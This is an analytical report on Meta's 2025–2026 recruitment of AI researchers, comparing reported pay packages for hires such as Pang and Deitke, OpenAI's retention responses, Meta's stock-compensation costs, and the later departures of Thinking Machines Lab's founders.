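Altman made the first public claim about what Meta was paying. In mid-June 2025, he said on his brother Jack's podcast that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports that Altman described signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly compensation of more than that.

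Employers usually pay a signing bonus in cash near the start, whereas the total value of a package covers several years. Taken literally, Altman's description of $100 million at the start and over $100 million in each year comes to more than $500 million over four years. But in early July, Wired reported that the best offers to researchers reached $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios added that an offer could exceed $100 million in the first year alone.

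Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, answered Altman at a company meeting in late June. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, in remarks leaked to The Verge and quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. He told employees that Altman had made it sound as if Meta were offering such sums to everyone, when it was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he also said that the $100 million was total compensation, not a signing bonus.

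Bosworth disputed how many people had received these offers and what the money covered, but he accepted that some offers reached $100 million. That concession is strong evidence because he was trying to play the offers down to employees who earned far less. Lutz puts the highest base salary for Meta's software engineers at $480,000 and says stock and bonuses can double or triple that. Triple that salary is $1.44 million a year, about a fiftieth of the $75 million a year that $300 million over four years would pay.

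Siegler thought Altman had probably confused the signing bonus with the whole package, perhaps on purpose. He found the claim about yearly pay even harder to believe, since it implied more than $100 million every year. The accounts mostly agree if the $100 million was one year's pay. An offer of $100 million in the first year and $200 million over the next three would match Wired's total, and a researcher describing it to Altman could easily have called the first payment a signing bonus. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* supports this reading, reporting that Meta's offers sometimes included far more cash and other readily spendable pay than rivals' stock options provided.

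Accounts differ on how the stock vested. Lutz, in an article that Fortune drafted partly with generative AI, writes that it often vested immediately. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing Bloomberg, says that Meta typically tied its grants to performance, that they could take longer than the usual four years to vest, and that Meta might vary payouts with its share price. Both could be true of the same package if Meta released some shares immediately to make the first year attractive and held back the rest to keep people from leaving.

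Stone called the reports of $300 million false and said that others had "misrepresented" Meta's packages "all over the place". *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* adds that Meta had hired ten people from OpenAI by then and had offered none of them $300 million, but it gives no source. If that is right, the largest offers went to executives, recruits from other companies or people who refused.

No recruit from OpenAI has a publicly confirmed pay package. Several reports said that Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai had received a $100 million signing bonus, which Beyer called "fake news", according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). His denial is believable, but it covers only a bonus, not what they would earn over four years. The evidence for Yu's figure is even weaker. The headline of 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a Chinese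 news report, says that Zuckerberg hired him for 700 million yuan, or about $100 million, but the text says only that Yu was very likely one of the people who received that much, citing his importance to the division and Altman's remarks on the podcast.

### Why most of those approached stayed

On the same podcast, Altman boasted that nobody of significance had accepted Meta's offers, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that researchers began to leave within days. Around July 1, he adjusted the claim, telling OpenAI's researchers in a message that Meta had hired "a few great people for sure" but had gone "quite far down their list". Zuckerberg had failed to hire Sutskever, who was probably near the top of any such list. Still, the people Altman was describing had led some of OpenAI's research groups, and he had reason to reassure those who remained.

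OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a fuller account in a podcast interview later that year. Roytburg (2025), in *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*, reports Chen's claim that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined. Chen also said he had not heard anyone, even people with offers from Meta, predict that the company would be the first to develop artificial general intelligence. This agrees with one of the reasons people familiar with the refusals gave Jin and Hagey.

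Chen's sample is biased. Researchers who accepted Meta's offers no longer reported to him, and those who stayed had little reason to tell him if they thought Meta would win. Those who stayed were also well paid. Nusca (2025) reports in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based compensation in 2025. That is an average of $2 million for each of the roughly 3,000 people it employed that August, and leading researchers presumably received much more. Many of them could therefore afford to prefer OpenAI's mission to Meta's money.

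### OpenAI's counter-measures

Chen had sounded less confident in June, when he told staff in a memo after the first departures that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". Wired obtained the memo, and The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* summarises it. Chen wrote that he and Altman were talking around the clock to employees who had offers. OpenAI was "recalibrating" pay, he wrote, but he would not keep people "at the price of fairness to others".

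That condition made it harder for OpenAI to match Meta's offers. If it had matched a $100 million offer to one researcher, colleagues with similar records would have asked for the same, and some could have obtained an offer from Meta just to prove their value. Zuckerberg had a similar problem with Meta's existing staff, but he was building a small new group and could pay it on a separate scale.

Seven other OpenAI executives added messages to Chen's memo. One advised staff to resist "ridiculous exploding offers", which expire quickly so that candidates cannot compare alternatives. OpenAI had closed most of its operations that week to let employees rest, and another executive warned that Meta would use the break to press them for quick decisions while they were away from colleagues.

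In August, on the eve of GPT-5's launch, Altman announced a special award for about 1,000 OpenAI employees, a third of the workforce. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* that the award covered researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety, and that Altman attributed it to "movement in the market". Top researchers would get several million dollars and engineers hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*.

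A $5 million award on this schedule pays $625,000 a quarter, or $2.5 million a year, which is a thirtieth of $75 million. It could not have kept anyone who was choosing purely on pay. But Meta made its largest offers to only a few people, and OpenAI also needed to keep the hundreds of others whom a rival might tempt with a much smaller raise. Quarterly payments gave them a reason to stay, assuming that those who left lost the remaining payments.

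OpenAI also changed its vesting rules, but the changes helped recruiting more than retention. In April 2025 it halved the 12-month wait for new employees' first stock, and in December it abolished the wait, according to Nusca. The April change came before Zuckerberg's campaign, so it cannot have been a response to it. A new engineer with a $4 million grant vesting monthly over four years who left after five months would get nothing under the 12-month rule, but about $417,000 with no wait. Abolishing the wait makes joining OpenAI less risky, which was the stated purpose, but new employees also lose less by leaving early.

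Chen copied some of Zuckerberg's personal touches. He told his interviewer that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to OpenAI researchers, and that he himself now took soup from a Korean restaurant to people he hoped to hire from Meta.

### Anthropic

Meta hired far fewer people from Anthropic, and the two known recruits, Pobar and Bakhtin, were both returning to Meta. Zuckerberg's memo describes Pobar as an 11-year Meta veteran who built programming and performance tools there, then worked on inference at Anthropic. Tulloch was also a systems engineer who had spent about 11 years at Meta. Former employees take less of a risk than strangers because they already know how the company works and have friends there who can tell them whether it has improved. The two hires fit the idea that Tulloch's history at Meta made him easier to recruit, though they are too few to show that Meta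 could hire only its own alumni from Anthropic.

Jin and Hagey suggest that Anthropic's staff were unusually loyal. All seven of its co-founders were still there, and many had met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, more than a decade earlier through effective altruism, a movement in which some people worried early on that AI could destroy humanity. Some had shared a house in San Francisco. This could explain why the founders stayed, though most of Anthropic's employees joined later and had no such history. Meta may also have hired few people from Anthropic because it made them few offers. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was not a major target for Meta's recruiters, and nobody has published how many of its employees Meta approached.

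### The resignations of August 2025

Wired reported in late August that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. Knight had most recently worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Rishabh Agarwal, who had joined Meta from Google DeepMind in April, resigned the same week and wrote that he "felt the pull to take on a different kind of risk".

Meta contested the significance of these departures. Its spokesman Dave Arnold told Field that only Knight had worked in TBD Lab, and that Verma and Agarwal had never started in roles there. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) dismissed this as hair-splitting. The distinction matters for judging Zuckerberg's campaign, because he had been spending heavily to recruit for TBD Lab, a small team within a division of thousands. But a researcher who returns to OpenAI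 within weeks of accepting a job at Meta is still a failed hire, whichever team he was meant to join.

Business Insider counted at least eight departures from the division, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Already Bleeding AI Talent Two Months Into Hiring Spree*. The count included longtime employees such as Chaya Nayak, who had worked at Meta for almost nine years and led product management for generative AI before moving to OpenAI. Her departure doesn't show whether the new recruits were staying.

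Meta nearly suffered a much more serious loss. Zhao threatened to quit and return to OpenAI, and even signed employment papers there, the Financial Times reported from four sources. Meta responded by making him chief scientist, according to The Decoder's summary of that report. Zuckerberg announced the appointment on July 25, writing that Zhao had been "our lead scientist from day one" and that Meta was now formalising the role. Stone likewise said that Zhao had been a leader of the lab from its start. These accounts could both be true, since Zhao could have led the research informally and still demanded the title as a condition of staying. But Wagner's article says Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, which is a reason to doubt that the post had always been his.

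If the story is right, Zhao's pay was not enough to keep him, and Meta persuaded him to stay by giving him status and probably more say over the research. No one has reported that it also raised his pay.

### Yu's departure and the recruits who remain

Yu stayed for 14 months. On August 14, 2026, he announced that he was leaving to found a startup, saying that hardly anyone was exploring a problem vital to humanity's future, which he did not name. 智东西 credits him with setting up TBD Lab with Zuckerberg and Wang and leading its work on multimodal models. Starting in April 2026, his team released Muse Spark, the division's first reasoning model, along with an image generator and a video generator. By the time he left, a reasoning model, which Meta had lacked in 2025, was already in use. Yu had passed his first anniversary at Meta, unlike Tulloch, who left a month after him, so Yu would have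 kept some of his stock even if none of it vested in the first year.

Meta continued to hire from OpenAI. Ten days after Yu's announcement, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, the Thinking Machines Lab co-founder who had returned to OpenAI earlier that year, had joined Meta Superintelligence Labs.

Ordinary engineers were moving in the opposite direction. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter, that OpenAI and Anthropic recruited heavily from Meta's staff after its layoffs in May 2026. When senior engineers resigned, Meta began offering them extra stock worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million to stay. Gergely confirmed three cases in which the engineer had an offer from Anthropic. Two turned Meta down, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later, forfeiting the stock. These few cases come from one writer's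 contacts, and none involves the researchers hired in 2025, but they suggest that by then Meta had as much trouble keeping people as OpenAI had in the summer of 2025.

Nobody appears to have published a full count of the 2025 recruits who have stayed. The closest is 智东西's article of August 14, 2026, which recalls the eleven people in Zuckerberg's memo and reports that Yu and Ruoming Pang, a recruit from Apple, had left. Only Yu was one of the eleven, so at most ten of them, and at most six of the seven from OpenAI, were still at Meta on that date. The article does not mention Zhao leaving, but it does not confirm that he or any of the others had stayed, and researchers sometimes leave without announcing it.

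The memo's list also omits Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai, Wei and Chung, as well as everyone Meta hired after June 2025. It omits Knight and Verma too, so a count based on it makes Meta's record look better than it was.

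## The pay packages accepted by Ruoming Pang and Matt Deitke

Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI models team, and Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had co-founded a startup in Seattle, both accepted offers from Meta. Their packages are therefore a better guide to what Meta agreed to pay than the offer Tulloch refused. Reporters never established what Meta paid any of its recruits from OpenAI, but they learned more about these two.

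### Pang's move from Apple

Pang joined Apple from Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. He ran the team of roughly 100 people that built the language models behind Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices. Gurman (2025), in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree*, reported on July 7 that Pang was leaving for Meta, which had offered him "tens of millions of dollars per year". Later that week, Bloomberg put the total at more than $200 million over several years, in a story that The Japan Times republished. The two figures are consistent, since $200 million over four or five years is $50 million or $40 million a year.

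According to Bloomberg's sources, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M*, recruits to Meta Superintelligence Labs received a salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, with the shares making up the largest part. The signing bonus could be higher for recruits who had to give up a valuable startup stake. TipRanks adds that much of the money depended on meeting performance targets and staying for years. These accounts describe the division's hires in general, and nobody has published how Pang's $200 million was divided, so his guaranteed pay is unknown.

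Apple did not try to match Meta's offer to Pang, which far exceeded what Apple paid any of its leaders except its chief executive, Tim Cook. Pang managed a team of 100 people, and several of his engineers were already telling colleagues that they planned to leave. If Apple had matched the offer, they would have had good reason to ask for more too. Apple was also less committed to Pang's work than Meta was. Gurman reports that Apple executives were considering models from OpenAI or Anthropic for a new version of Siri, and that these discussions had hurt morale on Pang's team.

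Zuckerberg denied in July that Meta was offering $200 million packages. Bloomberg's sources said Pang's package was in line with those of the division's other major hires, so if they were right, Meta had made several offers of about that size. Zuckerberg could have defended his denial by counting only guaranteed pay, or by valuing the shares without any rise in price. Bloomberg's figure may also be too high, and NewsNation cautioned that nobody had independently verified Pang's terms. But Bloomberg's two reports are consistent with each other, and its description of the conditions is more detailed than Zuckerberg's denial. $200 million is probably a fair description of what Meta promised if everything went well.

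### Pang's departure for OpenAI

At Meta, Pang oversaw AI infrastructure, work close to Tulloch's. He left in February 2026, after about seven months and before Meta had released Muse Spark. The Information, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, reported that OpenAI had hired him, and Reuters relayed the report in *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*.

Pang therefore cannot have received anything close to $200 million. If $20 million of the package was cash paid at the start and $180 million was stock vesting monthly over four years, he would have left with about $46 million at an unchanged share price. If none of the stock vested in the first year, he would have left with only the $20 million in cash, and Meta might have asked for part of that back. His new employer had made such moves easier two months earlier by abolishing the waiting period before new staff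 receive their first stock.

### Deitke's two offers

Deitke had dropped out of the University of Washington and worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle laboratory. According to Axios, he started Molmo there. Molmo is a chatbot that works with images and sound as well as text. In 2024 he co-founded Vercept, an AI startup.

*A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages* (Isaac, Tan and Metz, 2025), published in the New York Times on July 31, describes Matt Deitke's negotiations with Meta. Zuckerberg called Deitke, and Meta offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. Deitke turned it down because he wanted to stay with his startup, according to two people with knowledge of the talks. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta raised its offer to about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of that potentially paid in the first year.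 Deitke was so surprised that he asked his peers what to do. He accepted the offer after some of them urged him to take it.

In a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*, Deitke announced on July 21 that he had joined Meta the week before. The Times dates Zuckerberg's call only to the summer, so the refusal, the meeting and the second offer all took place within a matter of weeks.

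The many outlets that carried these figures all took them from the Times. The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025) and the Straits Times version are licensed copies of the article's opening, and Axios and IBTimes UK cite the original. Deitke did not respond to the Times, and Meta declined to comment. Deitke told GeekWire that Meta's project was "the most exciting bet I've seen", which confirms that he took the job but not how much it paid.

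Others who repeated the $100 million figure also made it sound more certain. The Times wrote that Meta would pay Deitke "potentially up to" that much in the first year, but Oneindia's *Mark Zuckerberg’s $1.5 Billion Offer Rejected by Mira Murati’s AI Cofounder* reported "$100 million guaranteed in the first year".

Deitke's package is harder to reconcile with Meta's public statements than Pang's. Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had told employees in June that only a small number of leadership roles came with exceptional pay. Pang fits that description because he had managed a large team, but Deitke was a researcher two or three years into his career. Many people on Zuckerberg's recruiting list had a doctorate, experience at a top laboratory and a part in research breakthroughs, and Deitke appears to have lacked one of these three main qualifications.

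No outlet appears to have reported that Deitke has left Meta, but no recent report confirms that he still works there. If he was still there in mid-July 2026, he had completed the year for which Meta might have paid him up to $100 million.

Like Deitke, Tulloch first refused Zuckerberg because he preferred to stay at his own startup. Meta doubled its offer to Deitke, and he accepted within weeks. Tulloch held out until October and, according to Axios's source, took less than Meta had first offered. Deitke's refusal may have been sincere, but it worked as well as hard bargaining would have, and after July 31 any candidate could read that it had raised his offer by $125 million. Tulloch apparently either didn't try this tactic or didn't succeed with it. Deitke's share of Vercept, a small young company, was probably worth far less than a founder's stake in Thinking Machines Lab, so Meta could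 outbid it with money alone.

### The three packages compared

The figures of $200 million, $250 million and $1.5 billion are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and the $1.5 billion is based on the best possible result for the stock. The table shows them side by side. For Tulloch, it uses the offer he refused, because the terms he accepted are secret.

| | Pang | Deitke | Tulloch's refused offer |
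|---|---|---|---|
| Reported total | More than $200 million | About $250 million | $1 billion, with a maximum of $1.5 billion |
| Period | "Several" years | Four years | At least six years |
| Average per year | $50 million if over four years | $62.5 million | $167 million, or $250 million at the maximum, if over six years |
| Guaranteed pay | Salary and possibly the signing bonus, amounts unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
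| Known conditions | Performance targets, years of service, share price | First-year payment only "potentially" up to $100 million | Top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance for the maximum |
| Source | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg | Two unnamed people, through the Times | Unnamed people, through the Journal |
| Meta's response | Declined to comment on Bloomberg's first report | Declined to comment | Called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

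Tulloch's offer was worth 2.7 times as much per year as Deitke's package, although the headline figures differ by a factor of six. Deitke's terms may also have been better for someone unsure about staying. If Meta paid him the full $100 million in the first year, he would have received 40% of his package after twelve months, while Tulloch would have received 17% of his on an even six-year schedule.

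The evidence is strongest for the conditions of Pang's package and the sequence of Deitke's offers. Tulloch's figure is the weakest of the three because it is the only one Meta directly disputed, although declining to comment on a figure does not confirm it.

Fortune (2025) puts median annual pay for Meta's research scientists at about $400,000. Deitke's package averaged about 156 times that per year, but it was near the top of the range even among Zuckerberg's recruits. Three people familiar with the process told Isaac and colleagues that Meta's first offers to engineers were mostly in the mid-tens of millions of dollars.

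### Stock pay in Meta's accounts

Meta does not publish what it spends on AI researchers, but it reports the cost of stock-based compensation for all its employees. Under American accounting rules, a company values an ordinary share grant at the share price on the grant date and spreads that cost over the vesting period. If the share price later doubles, the employee gains but the recorded cost does not change.

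Meta (2026) reported $20.4 billion of stock-based compensation for 2025, up 22% from $16.7 billion in 2024. Revenue grew at the same rate, and Deitke's package would account for little of the increase in compensation. Even if his whole $250 million had been stock valued on the day of the grant, it would have added $62.5 million a year, or 0.3% of the 2025 total.

The change is easier to see by quarter. Some of the figures below are differences between totals that Meta published for longer periods.

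| Quarter | Stock-based compensation, all staff | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $4.1 billion | $13.7 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $4.8 billion | $17.0 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $5.6 billion | $19.4 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $5.9 billion | $22.1 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $6.0 billion | $19.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $7.7 billion | $31.1 billion |

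Meta's stock pay in the last quarter of 2025 was $1.6 billion higher than a year earlier. The company had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers by August. If 50 recruits had been on Deitke's terms, paid entirely in stock, they would have cost about $780 million a quarter, nearly half of the increase. If they had averaged $50 million over four years, which is closer to the typical first offer, they would have cost about $156 million a quarter, a tenth of the increase. The recruits were a noticeable part of the rise but probably not most of it.

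Meta's own explanations also point to AI hiring. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, listed employee pay first among the causes of rising costs in that quarter, and Meta's prepared remarks for her January 2026 call attribute the growth in pay to technical hires, "particularly AI talent". She had said much the same in October, when Meta forecast, in a passage quoted by The Independent, that pay would be the second-largest contributor to cost growth in 2026, partly because that year would include a full year's pay for people hired during 2025. CFO Dive misreported this as a forecast that pay would be Meta's second-largest expense, but a fairly small cost can contribute a lot to growth if it rises quickly.

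In its January forecast, Meta projected total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion for 2026, up from $117.7 billion in 2025. It expected infrastructure to account for most of the roughly $48 billion increase, leaving less than half for pay and everything else.

The rise in stock pay then accelerated. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta recorded $2.8 billion more than a year earlier, an increase of 58%, although its headcount had fallen by 1%. That headcount still included about 8,000 people who had been laid off in May and would soon be removed from the count. Fifty people on Deitke's terms would account for just over a quarter of the increase. Later AI hires explain some of the rest, as presumably do larger grants to existing staff, including the retention offers Meta made to engineers after the layoffs.

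Stock pay also uses more cash than it seems to. When an employee's shares vest, Meta keeps some of them and pays the employee's income tax on all of them in cash. It spent $18.4 billion on these taxes in 2025. It also spent $26.2 billion buying back shares, which helped offset those it issued to staff, but it bought none in the following three quarters.

By then, Meta was spending nearly all its spare cash on data centers. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, noted that capital spending had nearly doubled in a year. Meta now plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay employees. This would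 let it keep issuing stock to recruits without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

### The hiring pause and the October job cuts

In August 2025, weeks after hiring Pang and Deitke, Meta paused hiring across its AI division. Field reports that it made exceptions for business-critical roles and was planning its headcount for 2026. A pause is natural after adding more than 50 people in a few months and reorganising the division. It did not mean that Zuckerberg had stopped wanting exceptional recruits, and Tulloch arrived less than two months later.

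In October, within two weeks of Tulloch's move, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division's older research group and its product and infrastructure teams, but none from TBD Lab. At the median pay of $400,000, 600 research scientists would cost $240 million a year, about as much as four people on Deitke's terms. Meta could easily afford both, so it was not necessarily cutting the jobs to pay for the recruits. Zuckerberg seems to have believed that a small group of very good people would get more done, as Wang had advised him in April. In January 2026 he told investors that "a single very talented person" could now finish projects that used to need big teams.

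### Whether the pay made sense for Meta

The usual defence of these sums compares them with the cost of hardware. Jordi Hays, co-host of the technology show TBPN, told the Times that a company spending $80 billion a year on capital projects should obviously spend another $5 billion on a world-class team. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* makes the same argument. At Deitke's average rate, fifty recruits would have cost $3.1 billion a year, or about 4% of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

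This shows that Meta could afford the packages, but the money could still have been wasted. A better argument is that good engineers make the hardware more useful. If a tenth of Meta's $72.2 billion of capital spending in 2025 went on equipment for training large models, someone who made that equipment 1% more productive would have saved about $72 million. That is more than Deitke's average annual pay and well above Pang's. A 1% improvement is a modest goal for an infrastructure engineer such as Pang or Tulloch.

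Two Meta employees gave the Times another version of the argument, that even absurd offers would be worthwhile if the new hires raised revenue by half a percent. Half a percent of Meta's 2025 revenue was $1 billion, enough to pay 16 people on Deitke's terms. Meta does make improvements of this size. Li reported that two changes to the models that choose which ads people see had together raised clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5% in a single quarter. But she did not connect that gain to the recruits of 2025, and it may be better evidence for the value of Meta's ordinary engineers.

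The vesting conditions also limited what Meta could lose. It did not have to pay $200 million for seven months of Pang's work.

Sceptics doubted from the start that money could produce a good laboratory. Fortune (2025) reported in June that, according to the investor Deedy Das, several researchers had rejected Zuckerberg's offers and taken jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. Das's firm has a stake in Anthropic. Pang's departure supports a related objection, that people who move for a very large offer may soon move again. If a recruit leaves early, Meta keeps his unvested stock, but it can still lose months of progress, and he can use his experience at a competitor. The Decoder (2025) relayed a Financial Times report of tension between Zuckerberg and Wang over the pace of the work, which Meta dismissed as "manufactured tension without basis in fact".

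The most serious cost of the packages may have been that they raised other employees' pay. Meta's stock compensation has risen by far more than the famous packages can account for, even as its workforce shrank. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because OpenAI and Anthropic were bidding for the same engineers. But Zuckerberg did more than anyone to establish that a researcher could be worth $250 million, and he then had to negotiate pay with tens of thousands of employees who knew that figure.

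Each package was a reasonable bet. Deitke's could pay for itself through a small improvement in Meta's very large business, and Pang's early departure saved Meta most of the cost of his. The recruitment campaign as a whole is harder to defend. Meta went from having no reasoning model to releasing Muse Wonder in about sixteen months, and Zuckerberg told investors in October 2026 that "our investments are paying off". But advertising still brought in $63.1 billion of that quarter's $64.6 billion in revenue, and Meta has not said how much of the growth came from the new models.

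## The other founders who left Thinking Machines Lab

Three months after Tulloch left, Thinking Machines Lab lost two more of its six co-founders in one evening. On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer. Rocket Drew reported in The Information that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced an hour later that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz.

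The two companies explained this differently. Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to a Core Memory report cited in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati had fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns. The two accounts of the sequence could both be true, and neither company appears to have published evidence about the alleged conduct. Simo also said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", so OpenAI was recruiting from the startup before the dismissal.

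Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, left the next day. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. None of the reports mentions Meta as a destination.

### The count of founding members at Meta

Meta's next known recruit from the startup was Joshua Gross, a software engineer who had helped build Tinker. He joined Meta's engineering leadership in March 2026, according to his LinkedIn profile. On April 21, The Next Web reported that Meta had hired five of the startup's founding members, including Gross and Tulloch.

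That number may have started as a misreading. Infinity Compliance's *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab*, citing Business Insider, calls Gross the fifth founding member to leave the startup in recent months. Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had left before him, so he could have been the fifth to leave even if only two of the five joined Meta.

On May 13, Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026) gave a more thorough count. It used LinkedIn profiles and four sources, and found that 13 of the 42-person founding team had left. Seven had gone to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to xAI. The April figure of five at Meta is therefore plausible, and may have been too low. But the article names only Tulloch and Gross among the seven, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

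"Founding member" is also a loose term, since only six people were co-founders. Gross's title was "founding member of the technical staff", and Kahn and Goldman describe Schoenholz as part of the founding team but not a co-founder. The company had 29 employees when Murati announced it in February 2025 and about 50 by the end of July, so a founding team of 42 probably includes people who joined months after the launch. A headline about Meta hiring five or seven "founders" misleads most readers, because by May it had hired one co-founder and six early employees.

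### The co-founders' moves in the summer of 2026

Weng, another co-founder, resigned in late July. Axios reported that she said the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* adds that OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was returning there to work on AI that helps build better AI.

Zoph and Metz both left OpenAI in August, about seven months after they had returned. Google appointed Zoph a research vice president, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), and a Google spokesman said he would bring his experience of reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team. Zoph had worked at Google from 2016 to 2022. Metz went to Meta, where he would report directly to Wang, according to Fried. About two weeks after Metz arrived, Tulloch told colleagues that he was leaving.

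| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines Lab | Next employer | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | Reportedly Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google, August 2026 |
| Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Murati | Still there | | |
| Schulman | No departure reported | | |

Meta has employed two of the six founders. It hired Tulloch directly from the startup and Metz from OpenAI.

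### Hires from Meta

Researchers also moved from Meta to Thinking Machines Lab. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that Soumith Chintala replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. Chintala had come from Meta, where he created PyTorch, the free software that many AI researchers use to build and train neural networks.

According to TechCrunch's *Meta's loss is Thinking Machines' gain*, by April 2026 the startup had hired more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. One was Piotr Dollár, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on fast training with Tulloch and seven others. Another, Weiyao Wang, had spent eight years at Meta working on systems that interpret images and other media. Business Insider also lists Kenny Yu, who came from TBD Lab, the group Zuckerberg had spent heavily to assemble.

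Thinking Machines Lab also hired from Apple, Microsoft and the coding company Cognition. It had about 140 employees in April and more than 150 in May, roughly three times as many as when Zuckerberg was trying to recruit its staff. Smaller companies had begun to worry that it would hire their staff away. Carina Hong, who runs the startup Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines Lab had tried harder than any other company to hire Axiom's researchers.

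These hires did not fully replace the people who left, because someone who has built a training system knows why it works the way it does, and even a good newcomer needs time to learn that. But Chintala and Dollár were senior people with long records, so the startup probably still had researchers whom other employers would want.

### Why the staff left

Business Insider's four sources attributed the departures mainly to very large offers from rivals and the date on which employees received their first shares. Many founding employees had a one-year cliff, meaning they waited a year for their first shares and then received more each month. Most of them had started in early 2025, so their wait ended in early 2026.

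Suppose an engineer's 0.2% stake in the company, worth $24 million at the July 2025 valuation, vested over four years with a one-year cliff. The engineer would get nothing by leaving after eleven months, but would own $6 million of shares after twelve and earn another $500,000 of them each month after that. This schedule gives the engineer much more reason to stay until the first anniversary than to stay after it.

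It explains the timing of the departures better than the decision to leave, for which the offers matter more. One person who left told Business Insider that some founding members had received offers of hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. An offer of $200 million over four years is worth $50 million a year, while the engineer in the example would earn $6 million a year in shares that might be impossible to sell. Even at a valuation of $50 billion, the shares would be worth $25 million a year.

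Competing pay offers were a problem further down the ranks too. The startup advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers. Sam Agre, a recruiter, told Business Insider that its staff were so hard to tempt that Agre sent them messages with "$1.5 million" in cash "and up" in the subject line. Kahn and Goldman's source, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff, said that some of those leaving in January had received "insane packages" to return to OpenAI.

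Pay explains the co-founders' decisions less well. A co-founder with 5% of the company would have earned $150 million a year in shares at the July 2025 valuation, at least as much as most of Meta's reported offers. Those shares were riskier than Meta's, and the co-founders' actual stakes aren't public, so money could still have mattered. But Weng gave a different reason, and 凤凰网 attributes Zoph's exit to disagreements with Murati.

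Kahn and Goldman suggest that young laboratories also lose people because they cannot get enough GPUs. Large companies buy so many chips that Nvidia serves them first. However, a startup with few customers can use nearly all its chips for research, while researchers at Meta or OpenAI have to share chips with products used by hundreds of millions of people. Chintala, Dollár and Yu left Meta for a company with far less computing power, which counts against the shortage as a general explanation. Access to more GPUs is still a plausible motive for people who want to train the largest models, as Tulloch may have wanted to.

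The third explanation is that the startup's product direction was unclear. The same former OpenAI researcher described "frustrations about the lack of clarity on where the product direction was going", but added that the company had recently resolved these problems. Zoph's new job fits the complaint, since at OpenAI he reported to Simo, who was in charge of products, and not to Chen, the head of research. But Safe Superintelligence had released no product, and the only departure from it that Kahn and Goldman mention is that of Gross, its chief executive. Researchers who joined a company to do research seem able to tolerate having no product, but they may be less patient when the company has promised one and keeps changing its plans.

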